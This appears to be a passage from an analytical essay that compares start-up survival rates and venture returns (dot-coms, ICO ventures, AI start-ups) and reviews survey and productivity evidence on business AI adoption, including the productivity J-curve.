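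Survival also varied by launch year. After three years, 36% of the firms that entered in 1999 had closed, compared with 48% of those from 2000 and 56% of those from 2001. The later firms were looking for customers and money after the funding collapse. A single survival rate for "dot-coms" averages over these differences, as would a single rate for "AI start-ups".

### Venture money and survival

Firms with venture capital were not measurably more likely to survive. Of those that raised no private money, 47% were still open in 2004. The share was 41% for firms that raised up to $1.1 million, 43% up to about $9 million, 49% up to $25 million and 67% above that. The last group contains only 40 firms, and most of the heavily funded firms had started early, when firms in general were more likely to survive. Once Goldfarb and colleagues allowed for the year of entry, their advantage was no longer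 statistically significant.

The phrase "unrelated to funding" overstates the finding. In one version of the model, venture-backed firms had an exit rate 23% lower than other firms, with an uncertainty range from about 50% lower to about 18% higher. The data are therefore consistent with either a large benefit or mild harm from venture capital. They do rule out the simple picture in which most well-funded firms survived and most others failed.

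The paper also raises a problem with comparing survival rates. A small website that pays its founder a salary is a success for the founder but a disappointment for a venture fund, which may close it to recover the remaining cash. Equal survival rates therefore can't show whether the venture-backed companies were better businesses, or whether venture funds harmed good small businesses by pushing them to spend too much.

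### Older industries and today's new businesses

Half the firms gone within a few years sounds like a disaster until one looks at how other new industries began. Goldfarb and colleagues compared yearly exit rates using data that Kenneth Simons had collected on four of them:

| Industry | Early years | Shakeout | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 15% (1900–1909) | 21% (1910–1911) | 18% (to 1919) |
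| Tyres | 10% (1905–1920) | 30% (1921) | 19% (1922–1931) |
| Televisions | 15% (1950–1952) | | |
| Penicillin | 5.6% (1943–1954) | | 6.1% (1955–1978) |
| Dot-coms | 1% (1999) | 14% (2000–2004) | |

The average dot-com exit rate covers the worst years of the crash and is still below the shakeout rates for cars and tyres. Manufacturing studies usually count an acquired plant as an exit, and counting the 57 acquired dot-coms that way would raise the yearly rate to nearer 16%. But the sample has no firms that entered after 2001, which biases the rate upward. In television manufacturing, leaving out later entrants would at least double the measured exit rate. The dot-com rate seems about normal for a new industry, though some new industries, such as penicillin, lose far fewer firms, and about two thirds of new manufacturers in general survive five years.

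Survival was similar in a second group of dot-coms. Laseter and two colleagues followed nearly 2,000 online business-to-business marketplaces, and 55% stayed active for at least two years after the NASDAQ's low point in September 2002.

Official statistics cover ordinary new businesses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed private workplaces that opened in March 2013, and its figures can stand next to the Kaplan–Meier estimates for the dot-coms:

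| Years after opening | All US private sector | Information sector | Dot-coms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 97% |
| 2 | 69% | 64% | 85% |
| 3 | 61% | 56% | 75% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 51% | 44% | 53% |
| 10 | 35% | 29% | |

Dot-coms had a slightly higher five-year survival rate than American businesses as a whole, and a clearly higher one than the information sector, which includes software publishers, broadcasters and film companies and is the nearest official category to a software start-up. Ordinary businesses close fastest at the start, with an exit rate of 20% in the first year and under 9% in the fifth, while the dot-com rate climbed from 3% to 16%. Part of the reason is that the dot-com figures cover only firms that had launched, which excluded the weakest before counting began. The crash explains much of the rest, because it fell in the second and third years of life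 for most dot-coms.

The official numbers describe establishments, which are usually single locations. Grimoldby (2026) explains in *The Age of Oregon’s Private Business Establishments* that one firm may own several, and that an establishment's age is measured from the first quarter in which it reports employees. A new branch of an old bank therefore counts as a birth, and a founder working alone isn't counted. Knaup found in *Characteristics of Survival* that about 60% of the establishments that opened in the spring of 1998, during the dot-com period, still existed two years later, and 13% were gone within six months.

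Laseter and Kirsch chose a more flattering comparison, independent restaurants, of which only 39% lasted three years in the late 1990s. That figure looks low, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005) puts survival in leisure and hospitality at 65% after two years and 44% after four, only slightly below the average for all industries.

Survival rates also vary with the year a business starts. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that 51.6% of the businesses that started in March 2019 were still open in March 2024, and that the 2018 and 2019 groups had the best five-year survival on record. Pandemic loans, stimulus payments and very low interest rates probably helped. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, one-year survival then fell in most regions for businesses started in 2021 and 2022. The comparison group for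 an AI start-up from 2019 therefore had unusually favorable conditions, while the group for one from 2022 had less favorable ones.

A company buying AI tools can use these tables to estimate whether a supplier will last. If it signs a three-year contract with a two-year-old start-up, the information sector's rates imply about a 70% chance (44.3 divided by 63.5) that the supplier will still be open when the contract ends. With three such suppliers and independent risks, the chance that all of them last is about one in three. A supplier's closure might therefore lead a company to abandon a system even after a working pilot.

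### How often venture investments lose money

Investors lose money more often than firms close. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) found that about 55% of venture-backed start-ups ended at a loss to their investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the proceeds.

More recent data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures cover over 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013, each a single round of investment in one company. Almost two thirds returned less than the amount invested, and about 4% returned more than ten times that amount. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports that an updated count gave nearly the same result despite years of rising markets. These results are much worse than venture investors' common claim that a third of their investments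 lose money, a third break even and a third make money.

The loss rate is lower when measured by dollars invested than by number of financings. According to Correlation figures quoted in Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return*, 51% of the capital in companies whose investors had cashed out over the previous decade lost money. Larger rounds tend to go to companies that are already doing well, so the typical dollar is at less risk than the typical financing. The same database can therefore produce a loss rate of "half" or "two thirds", depending on the measure.

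Profits depend on very few investments in either case. Hendershott studied 435 venture-backed dot-coms and found that their overall profit came from a handful of early investments. Hendershott thought those investors had spotted the best opportunities early, which is different from the companies having gained by being first into their markets.

Timing seems to matter as much for funds as it did for the dot-coms. In *AI and U.S. Venture Returns*, Coats (2026) plotted Correlation's returns by year of investment. Returns on software investments rose for about five years after the internet took off around 1993, and again after smartphones and cloud computing arrived in the late 2000s. Biotechnology returns rose similarly after the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They did not rise after the sequencing of the human genome was finished in 2003, and those of the following years were among the sector's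 worst. Coats thinks this is because the genome took decades to produce better drugs, whereas the other three advances led straight to products that people wanted. On this account, AI resembles the internet more than the genome.

The account is plausible, but it rests on four cases, and Coats concedes that profitable shifts are easy to pick out afterwards. Coats also works for Correlation, which invests in AI companies and invites readers to bring it more. Even if the pattern is real, later investments may do badly. Five good years counted from ChatGPT's release would end in late 2027, and investments in internet companies near the end of their boom did very badly.

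### Start-ups that sold tokens

The closest thing to survival data for blockchain start-ups covers companies that raised money through initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which a start-up sells digital tokens to the public, often before its product exists. These companies were mostly public cryptocurrency ventures and had little to do with enterprise blockchain.

Benedetti and Kostovetsky (2018), in *Digital Tulips*, collected 2,390 completed initial coin offerings that had raised $12 billion. They could not see the companies' accounts, so they treated a venture as dead if it posted nothing on Twitter in the fifth month after its sale ended. By that test, only 44.2% were alive after 120 days. Bloomberg's *Half of ICOs Die Within Four Months After Token Sales Finalized* reported this as 56% of crypto start-ups "that raise money through token sales" dying within four months.

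Many of the ventures counted as dead had reported raising no money. In the breakdown in CoinDesk (2018), 83% of the 694 offerings that disclosed no capital and never listed their token on an exchange had stopped posting. Some of them had probably refunded their buyers, some were frauds, and some may never have held a sale. The share that had stopped posting was 52% among ventures that raised money but were not listed, and 16% among listed ones. If those two groups are similar in size, about a third of the funded ventures had stopped posting.

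Silence on Twitter is also a rough sign of failure, because a start-up that has just finished selling tokens has less reason to advertise. *The long-run performance of Initial Coin Offerings* used company databases to follow 523 American and European ventures that had successfully raised money by selling tokens between 2015 and 2021. Of these, 12% had failed, and 31% had gone on to another funding round, a stock-market listing or a merger. Over half had neither outcome on record. The 12% figure is almost certainly too low, because small companies often close without telling anyone and a database may go on listing them as active.

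These two studies give failure rates of 56% after four months and 12% over several years for the same kind of venture. The first includes every venture that announced a sale and counts those that went silent as failed, while the second includes only ventures that raised money and counts the silent ones as surviving. *Blockchain Lifecycle Prediction* (2026) counts tokens instead of ventures and reports that 3.7 million, or 52.7% of the total, had stopped trading. Anyone can create a token in minutes, so most of those were never companies.

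### AI start-ups from 2018 to 2024

Goldfarb and colleagues studied dot-com survival by finding a list of start-ups drawn up before the outcomes were known and checking what happened to each one. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI, so there is no reliable survival rate for AI start-ups from 2018 to 2024, and no good comparison with other start-ups of the same age.

A database search today would overstate the survival rate of AI start-ups, because only companies that survive can adopt the AI label later. Suppose 1,000 software start-ups were founded in 2018, 100 of them worked on AI from the outset, and 44% of both groups lasted five years. In 2023, a fifth of the 396 surviving non-AI companies, about 80, start calling themselves AI companies. A search for "AI start-ups founded in 2018" would then find the original 100, of which 44 are alive, and the 80 converts, all alive. The apparent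 survival rate would be 124 out of 180, or 69%. Investors and databases applied the label loosely even in 2019, so this error is likely to be large.

If AI start-ups closed at the rate official figures show for information businesses that opened in 2013, about 34% of those founded in 2018 would still be open in 2026, along with 44% of those from 2021 and 64% of those from 2024. Hundreds of closures a year would then be normal, and news stories about them would not be evidence of a collapse. A high overall survival rate would not show that the sector was healthy either, since a group made up mostly of young firms always has one.

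Returns to investors are also still unclear. Coats thinks too little time has passed since 2022 to see AI's effect, but offers two acquisitions as early signs. Databricks, a data company, paid over $1 billion each for MosaicML, which helped firms train their own models, and Neon, a database maker. Correlation had invested in both, and Neon was an AI company only in the sense that AI had increased demand for its product. Coats also wrote in March 2025 that the market for new share offerings by venture-backed companies had been largely shut since February 2022, the longest such stretch in Correlation's data. Investors would therefore have had few chances to cash out of AI start-ups in those years, however good the companies were.

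Some of the best-known outcomes don't fit the categories. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, which had raised over $1 billion to build a chatbot, and paid to license its models. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. None of the three companies closed or was formally bought. Character.AI kept its chatbot running, so Goldfarb and colleagues' rule would make it a survivor, though it had lost the people who built the technology and its investors had been paid off. Humane, which made a wearable AI device, sold most of its assets to HP in February 2025 for about half of what it had raised, and the devices stopped working. A count that treats every acquisition as survival would make Humane a survivor, as it would MosaicML.

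### Does anyone know that 90% of AI start-ups fail?

No dataset appears to support the claim that 90% of AI start-ups fail, a figure people also guessed for the dot-coms. People repeat the claim without giving a sample, a date or a definition of failure.

The 90% failure figure is very hard to believe if it means that 90% of start-ups close within five years. That would take an annual exit rate of 37%, more than two and a half times the dot-com average and higher than the tyre makers' 30% in their worst year. Mining and oil and gas, the industry with the lowest survival in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table, still had a quarter of its businesses open after ten years.

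Without a time limit, the claim is nearly true but gives no information about AI. Rim reports that about 20% of American businesses reach their twentieth year and about 13% reach their thirtieth. If failure means returning less than ten times the investment, over 96% of venture financings fail, in every industry.

### What a surviving firm proves

A firm that stays open may be worth very little to its investors. Only 61 of the 376 surviving dot-coms had a website among the 100,000 most visited, so about one in thirteen of the firms that launched survived with a substantial audience. A count of firms also gives a two-person website the same weight as a company with thousands of staff. More than 100,000 dot-com workers lost their jobs in the ten months to July 2001, although most dot-coms stayed open during that period.

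A start-up's survival is even weaker evidence about its technology. In 1999 the online grocer Webvan signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated distribution centres, after selling $395,000 of groceries and losing $35.1 million in six months. It built three, ran them at 30% to 40% of capacity and filed for bankruptcy in 2001. FreshDirect sold groceries online from one building in Queens, and by 2006 it had 250,000 customers and was making a profit. Shoppers were willing to buy food online, so Webvan's closure was evidence about its costs rather than about demand.

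A high survival rate isn't always good news. Goldfarb and colleagues suspect that so many dot-coms lasted because too few had started. Belief in the Get Big Fast strategy kept other founders out, which left the rest with less competition. Laseter and Kirsch argue that if twice as many had launched, a larger share might have failed, but more good businesses would have emerged. The evidence for this is thin, since only the high survival rate supports it, and luck or demand could also explain that rate.

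Many AI start-ups could close even as their customers do well. Menlo estimates that frontier labs are taking a growing share of companies' spending on generative AI. When a lab adds contract review or meeting notes to a chatbot that a company already pays for, a start-up selling only that feature may lose its customers within months, while those customers keep doing the same work with AI.

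## Representative company surveys and productivity studies of AI

Statistical agencies and central banks have studied samples of companies meant to represent all firms. They found that AI use is growing quickly, but average gains are small and most firms have seen no visible effect yet. Most of the project surveys can't show whether companies that buy AI gain from it, because they reached conference audiences, data chiefs and consultants' contacts, whereas about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Start-up closures can't show this either.

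### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so each firm is surveyed about every twelve weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms, or one in ten, replied in each round, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). AI users may be more or less willing to reply than other firms. That would bias the estimated level of AI use, but it would distort the trend only if their willingness changed over time.

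The Bureau has changed its question twice since it began asking about AI in 2023:

| Period | What the firm had done in the previous two weeks | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Used AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | The same | About 10% |
| To 16 November 2025 | Used AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| To 4 October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| To 1 November 2026 | The same, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

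The first two figures come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the rest from Census data compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The jump in November 2025 came mostly from a change in the question's wording. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the old question was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. A plumber who wrote adverts with ChatGPT could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The second change had little visible effect. An executive order made the Bureau call AI "Super Intelligence" from 19 October 2026, with a note that this was the new name for AI. The share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%.

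The longest run of comparable recent figures therefore starts in November 2025. Over the following eleven months, the share of firms using AI rose by about two fifths. Firms had predicted this growth fairly well. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added that winter. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, they found that firms' plans implied 22% would be using AI within six months. The actual share between mid-May and mid-July 2026 was 20.6% to 21.7%.

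In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of this series in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from around 14% to 12%. The dip was short, but it misled people into thinking that large companies were losing interest. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Use among those firms, as measured by the broader question, had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

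Most firms that use AI do so narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Use also varies a lot by industry, from about 14% of retailers in May 2026 to almost 40% of firms in the information sector.

A fair comparison of AI with blockchain would ask the same firms the same question about both technologies every year and record which firms had stopped using them. The published Census shares don't show how many firms stopped using AI, because each share is the net result of firms starting and stopping. A much rougher comparison is with 451 Research's finding that production use of blockchain did not grow in the two years to 2020. The two surveys used different samples and definitions, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain why blockchain use looked flat while AI use grew by two fifths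 in under a year.

### Why McKinsey's figure is so much higher

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one function, about the same as the 88% of a year before. At the end of 2025, estimates for the United States and McKinsey's worldwide figure compared as follows:

| Survey | Who answered, and how the answers count | What counted as use | Result |
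|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms of all sizes, one vote each | Any use in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Census Bureau | The same firms, weighted by employees | The same | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Generative AI at work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives, weighted by employees | Any AI technology | 78% |
| McKinsey | Online respondents worldwide | Regular use in at least one function | 88% |

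The usual explanation for the gap is company size. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* quotes a 2025 paper by Baily and colleagues that gave this explanation for an earlier gap, 9% against 72%, and Zolas and colleagues said the same about the 2018 figures. Size does matter, since more than a third of McKinsey's 2026 respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey weights its answers by each country's GDP, which does not correct for company size.

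But firm size can't explain most of the gap. Weighting Census firms by employment raises the share using AI only from 18% to 32%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was only 40.7% in October 2026. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the heaviest users Bonney and colleagues found, it was 50% to 60%.

The way the question is asked probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list that included text generation, image processing and robotics, and counted a firm as a user if they ticked anything. A list reminds people of software they would not have thought of as AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census survey that asked manufacturing plants about specific AI uses and technologies, and 22.8% of roughly 28,500 plants reported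 at least one in 2021. Two years later, 3.7% of firms answered yes to the Bureau's single question about using AI to produce goods and services. The list is probably an important reason for this difference, but not the only one, because the plant survey over-represented large plants.

Survey results also depend on who responds. Allen notes that about one in ten people who answer the Census survey say they do not know whether their firm uses AI, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) describe McKinsey's survey as a paid internet survey and point out that nobody can be sure the people who answer such surveys are executives. People at companies with no interest in AI also have little reason to finish a questionnaire about it.

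The Census figure is the best estimate of how many American businesses use AI, and the population survey gives the best estimate of how many workers do. Allen treats the 78% as an upper limit on the share of people who work somewhere that offers AI tools. McKinsey's figure is the least reliable of the five, although changes between its surveys may still be informative if the same kinds of people keep answering.

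### What nearly 6,000 executives saw, and what they expect

Yotzov and colleagues designed their study to avoid these problems. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions, through surveys run by three central banks and an Australian university. The American and British surveys recruit participants by telephone to confirm their identities, and do not pay them. Across the four countries, 69% of firms were using some form of AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The 69% figure is not quite a share of all firms, because the British survey excludes those with fewer than ten employees and Allen describes the American result as weighted by employment.

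Over the previous three years, 89% of the executives had seen no effect of AI on productivity, which the survey defined as sales volume per employee, and more than 90% had seen none on employment. The Census Bureau found similar results for employment, with 95.7% of respondents reporting no change over six months and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

The 89% is close to MIT NANDA's 95%, but it includes firms that do not use AI. If all the non-users answered "no effect", 11 of every 69 users, or about one in six, saw some change in productivity. The 89% also reflects effects on the whole firm, so a tool that pays for itself many times over in one department may not show up.

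To get an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted a small gain (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. AI had raised productivity by about 0.29% over three years. For the next three years the same executives expected 1.4%, nearly five times as much. Most of that forecast comes from a few of them. Some 60% expected no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one, so

$$0.25 \times 2.5\% + 0.12 \times 7.5\% \approx 1.5\%$$

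and the few who expected losses bring it down to about 1.4%. The optimistic 12% supply three fifths of the total.

Executives in these surveys have predicted their own firms' sales and employment well a year ahead, which is some reason to trust their forecast for AI. But they have years of practice at forecasting sales and very little at forecasting the effects of AI. McKinsey's respondents forecast those effects badly. In 2025, 32% of them expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% of those at organisations using AI said that it had. The three-year gain that British executives expected rose from 1.5% in the spring of 2025 to 1.9% the following winter, although nearly nine in ten had still seen no effect. American employees expected a gain of 0.9%, while American executives who answered the same questions expected 2.3%.

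### A survey that found larger gains

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs and other executives in the same winter for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, respondents thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. This appears to conflict with the other survey, in which nine in ten executives saw no effect.

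Part of the answer is that Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker, which produced the 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and headcount, and subtracted one from the other:

$$\text{implied productivity growth} = \text{revenue growth due to AI} - \text{employment growth due to AI}$$

This came to 0.6% and is the closer match to sales per employee, the measure Yotzov and colleagues used. At a firm with 100 staff, 0.6% is worth a little more than half an employee.

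An average can also be positive when most firms gain nothing. The median firm reported no gain on either measure, and at least three quarters of firms had no gain on the implied measure. *Firm Data on AI* reports a similar pattern.

Some difference remains, since 0.6% in one year is still about twice 0.29% over three years. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales volume, which, unlike revenue, doesn't rise just because a firm raises its prices. Baslandze and colleagues also drew some respondents from Nasdaq-listed companies, a finance executives' association and Duke University alumni, and their median firm had 118 employees. Reweighting the sample to match the economy barely changed the averages, though weights can't correct for differences in firms' willingness to answer. The gains may also have been speeding up, in which case most of a three-year total would fall in 2025. Baslandze and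 colleagues consider the two sets of findings broadly consistent, which seems right.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between 1.8% and 0.6% in their study is mainly a delay, because better and faster work takes time to turn into sales. They note that in all four sectors, the gain executives reported for 2025 roughly equals the implied gain executives expect for 2026. This is weak support, because the same executives made the 2026 forecast, and the two figures would also match if they were too optimistic about AI.

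Much of the saved time may also never become output that customers pay for. Suppose an analyst finishes a report in four hours instead of six and spends the other two making the slides nicer. The finance chief could reasonably report higher productivity, but revenue and headcount would not change.

The study has some evidence on which firms turn AI into revenue. Executives who invested in AI to develop products or reach customers reported larger implied gains, while those who invested to cut costs did not. Firms that invested had implied gains one percentage point higher than firms that did not, but among investors, spending more was not measurably linked to larger gains in 2025. These results do not prove that the investment caused the gains, because better-run firms may be more likely both to invest and to grow.

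### More scaling, no more profit

McKinsey's 2026 survey, which ran in May and June, shows a starker version of the same gap between individuals and companies. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit, essentially the same as in 2025. Over that year, the share scaling AI across the organisation rose from 38% to 44%, but the share who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant stayed at about 6%.

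Chance could move a figure like 37% by about three points between two surveys of 1,719 people, so it could hide a small improvement but not a large one.

New users with no results yet may have lowered the averages in BCG's surveys. They explain little of McKinsey's results, because nearly nine in ten of its respondents were already at organisations using AI the year before, which left few newcomers.

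A simpler reason for the small effects is that people do not use AI much. American employees in the Yotzov study averaged 1.8 hours of AI use a week, and the executives 1.5 hours. Studies of particular jobs, such as customer support, have found productivity gains of about 15% to 30%. At those rates, work that takes 1.8 hours with AI would have taken between 2.1 and 2.3 hours without it. The saving is 16 to 32 minutes, or about 1% of a 40-hour week, and some of that will not show up in the accounts.

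If this explanation is right, nothing is wrong with the tools or the firms, and gains should grow roughly in step with use. Signs of heavier use since those surveys closed include the steep rise in company spending on AI during 2026. Partway through that rise, one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said running costs were already limiting their use of AI.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists have a more ambitious explanation, which predicts that productivity will look bad before it looks good. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, delivers its full benefits only after firms have changed much else, including their procedures, training, job descriptions and data practices. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that national accounts mostly miss this work. Staff who spend a year redesigning how a company operates produce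 something valuable, but it does not count as output because nobody sells it.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees, each of whom brings in $100,000 of sales a year. In years 2 and 3, it assigns ten of them to rebuild its processes around AI. In year 4, those ten return to their usual jobs, and each of the 100 employees brings in $108,000.

| Year | Sales | Measured sales per employee | Value of the redesign work | Sales plus redesign |
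|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0m | $100,000 | $0 | $10.0m |
| 2 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $1.0m | $10.0m |
| 3 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $1.0m | $10.0m |
| 4 | $10.8m | $108,000 | $0 | $10.8m |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, stays down, then jumps by 20%, forming a J-shaped curve. If the redesign was worth what it cost, the company never produced less than before, and the dip appears only because the accounts don't count the redesign as output.

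The leap is also partly an illusion. By year 4 the company is using $2 million worth of know-how that isn't in its accounts. If such an investment normally earns 20% a year, $0.4 million of the extra $0.8 million is the ordinary return on it, and only the other $0.4 million is a gain in efficiency. Official statistics therefore understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this reasoning to US data on computer hardware and software. They calculated that by the end of 2017 productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figures implied. In their 2018 working paper, they found that the effect for AI was still small but growing.

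The model assumes that firms make the complementary investment. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions and changes nothing else is not building up a hidden asset, so it has no reason to expect the upward part of the curve. That may describe many companies. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of everyone else. The high-performing group has only about 100 respondents, and profitable firms may have more money for redesigning workflows, but the pattern is what the model predicts.

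### Did American factories follow the curve?

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far of AI's effect on productivity. Working with the Census Bureau, the researchers linked plants' answers about AI in 2021 to their production records, and separately followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. They studied predictive AI, such as machine vision for spotting defects or software for scheduling maintenance.

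The researchers found a productivity dip among plants that used more AI. They built an index of how many AI uses and technologies each plant had, and a plant one standard deviation higher on it had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, meaning output relative to all the measured inputs. They then tried to separate AI's effect from the kind of plant that chooses it, using differences in whether a shortage of AI skills had held plants back. This method put the loss at about 44%, which they interpret as the loss at plants on the margin of adopting AI, not at the typical user. The results are good evidence that AI lowered productivity at these plants, but the two estimates are too far apart to establish by how much.

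These losses are real, unlike the accounting illusion in the example above. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which is consistent with disrupted production. Older plants did worst, apparently because they had more to lose when they reorganized around a new system. About half of their loss was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked, such as regular reviews of targets and of the causes of faults.

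There is less evidence for the upward part. Among younger plants, those one standard deviation higher on the index had about 2% more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Heavier AI use was also associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in the sector shrank by 1.5%.

But this growth is measured only among plants that survived. Suppose that 100 equal plants adopt AI, ten close and the other 90 grow by 5%. A study of the survivors would find 5% growth, even though the original group's total output had fallen by 5.5%. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge this condition. They also did not know when each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they could not determine when the gains overtook the losses.

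The work is still preliminary, and its claims have become more cautious. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, published by the Census Bureau, described "causal evidence" of a J-shaped return, a phrase missing from the December 2025 abstract. The study suggests that an early loss is normal for AI in factories and that a later recovery is plausible for the plants that survive, particularly young ones. Whether this pattern applies to generative AI in offices is uncertain. A chatbot does not require anyone to rearrange a production line, so both the early loss and the eventual gain might be smaller.

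### Electric motors and adoption lags

People who expect AI's returns to come late usually cite the economic historian Paul David, who asked in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* why computers had not yet raised productivity. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

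The first factories to switch to electricity gained little, because they often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts and belts. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, which let owners build lighter, single-storey factories and place machines in the order the work needed. Productivity growth in manufacturing surged in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

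Fitting AI into an unchanged process looks like the first stage, and McKinsey's redesigned workflows look like the second. The resemblance to David's case is real, but how far along AI appears depends on the starting date. Counting from the release of ChatGPT, AI in 2026 is about where electric power was in 1886, when nobody could have expected results from it. Counting from the machine learning that companies were buying in 2018, or from the expert systems of the 1980s, the equivalent date is later.

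Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption delays more systematically in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. By that standard AI is spreading very quickly, with a quarter of American firms using it four years after ChatGPT. But these lags don't measure how long a technology takes to pay off once adopted, and AI's payoff has yet to arrive.

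Both precedents also have the survivor bias that made the hype cycle look right. Electricity paid off, and all 15 of Comin and Hobijn's technologies spread widely enough to leave records in many countries. These cases show that a useful technology can take decades to pay off, but not how often a technology with poor early results eventually does.

### When "later" becomes an excuse

In year 2 of the invented company, sales per employee were down 10%. They would have been down just as much if the ten employees had spent the year on a worthless redesign. A believer in the J-curve and a sceptic could both take this dip as confirmation, and believers could have defended blockchain pilots the same way in 2019. The claim that returns come later is compatible with any result unless it includes a date.

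The optimists could also be wrong if AI's gains turn out to be real but modest. Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will add no more than about 0.66% to American total factor productivity over ten years, while Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani put the boost to labour productivity growth from generative AI at 1.5 percentage points a year. Firms would be right to buy AI in both cases, but only the larger estimate would justify comparing it to electricity.

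The surveys do contain forecasts specific enough to fail:

| Measure | Result so far | What would count against "returns come later" |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' estimate of AI's effect on productivity over three years (Yotzov and colleagues) | 0.29% | Still far below the forecast 1.4% when the same surveys ask at the end of 2028 |
| Gain implied by revenue and headcount (Baslandze and colleagues) | 0.6% in 2025 | A 2026 result nearer to 0.6% than to the forecast 1.8% |
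| Organisations reporting any profit from AI (McKinsey) | 37% in 2025 and in 2026 | Still about 37% in 2028, while the share scaling AI keeps rising |
| Firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 25.0% in autumn 2026 | A lasting fall, especially among firms that began early |

The best test would follow individual firms over time. If the J-curve is right, by about 2028 companies that reorganised around AI in 2023 should be ahead of similar companies that did not, even when the average includes firms that closed. If they are level or behind, the initial dip was a loss that brought no later advantage. Averages over all users can't test this because they mix firms at different stages. The four surveys behind *Firm Data on AI* will run twice a year from 2026, and repeated answers from the same firms could show whether gains grow with experience.

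Because AI changes every year, a company whose 2023 chatbot never paid off can say that the period for judging returns began again with AI agents in 2026. Sometimes this will be true, because agents can do work that the chatbot could not. But the money spent on the chatbot still earned no return, and any later profit belongs to the new investment. Each test should therefore start when the firm spent the money, whatever model it buys next.
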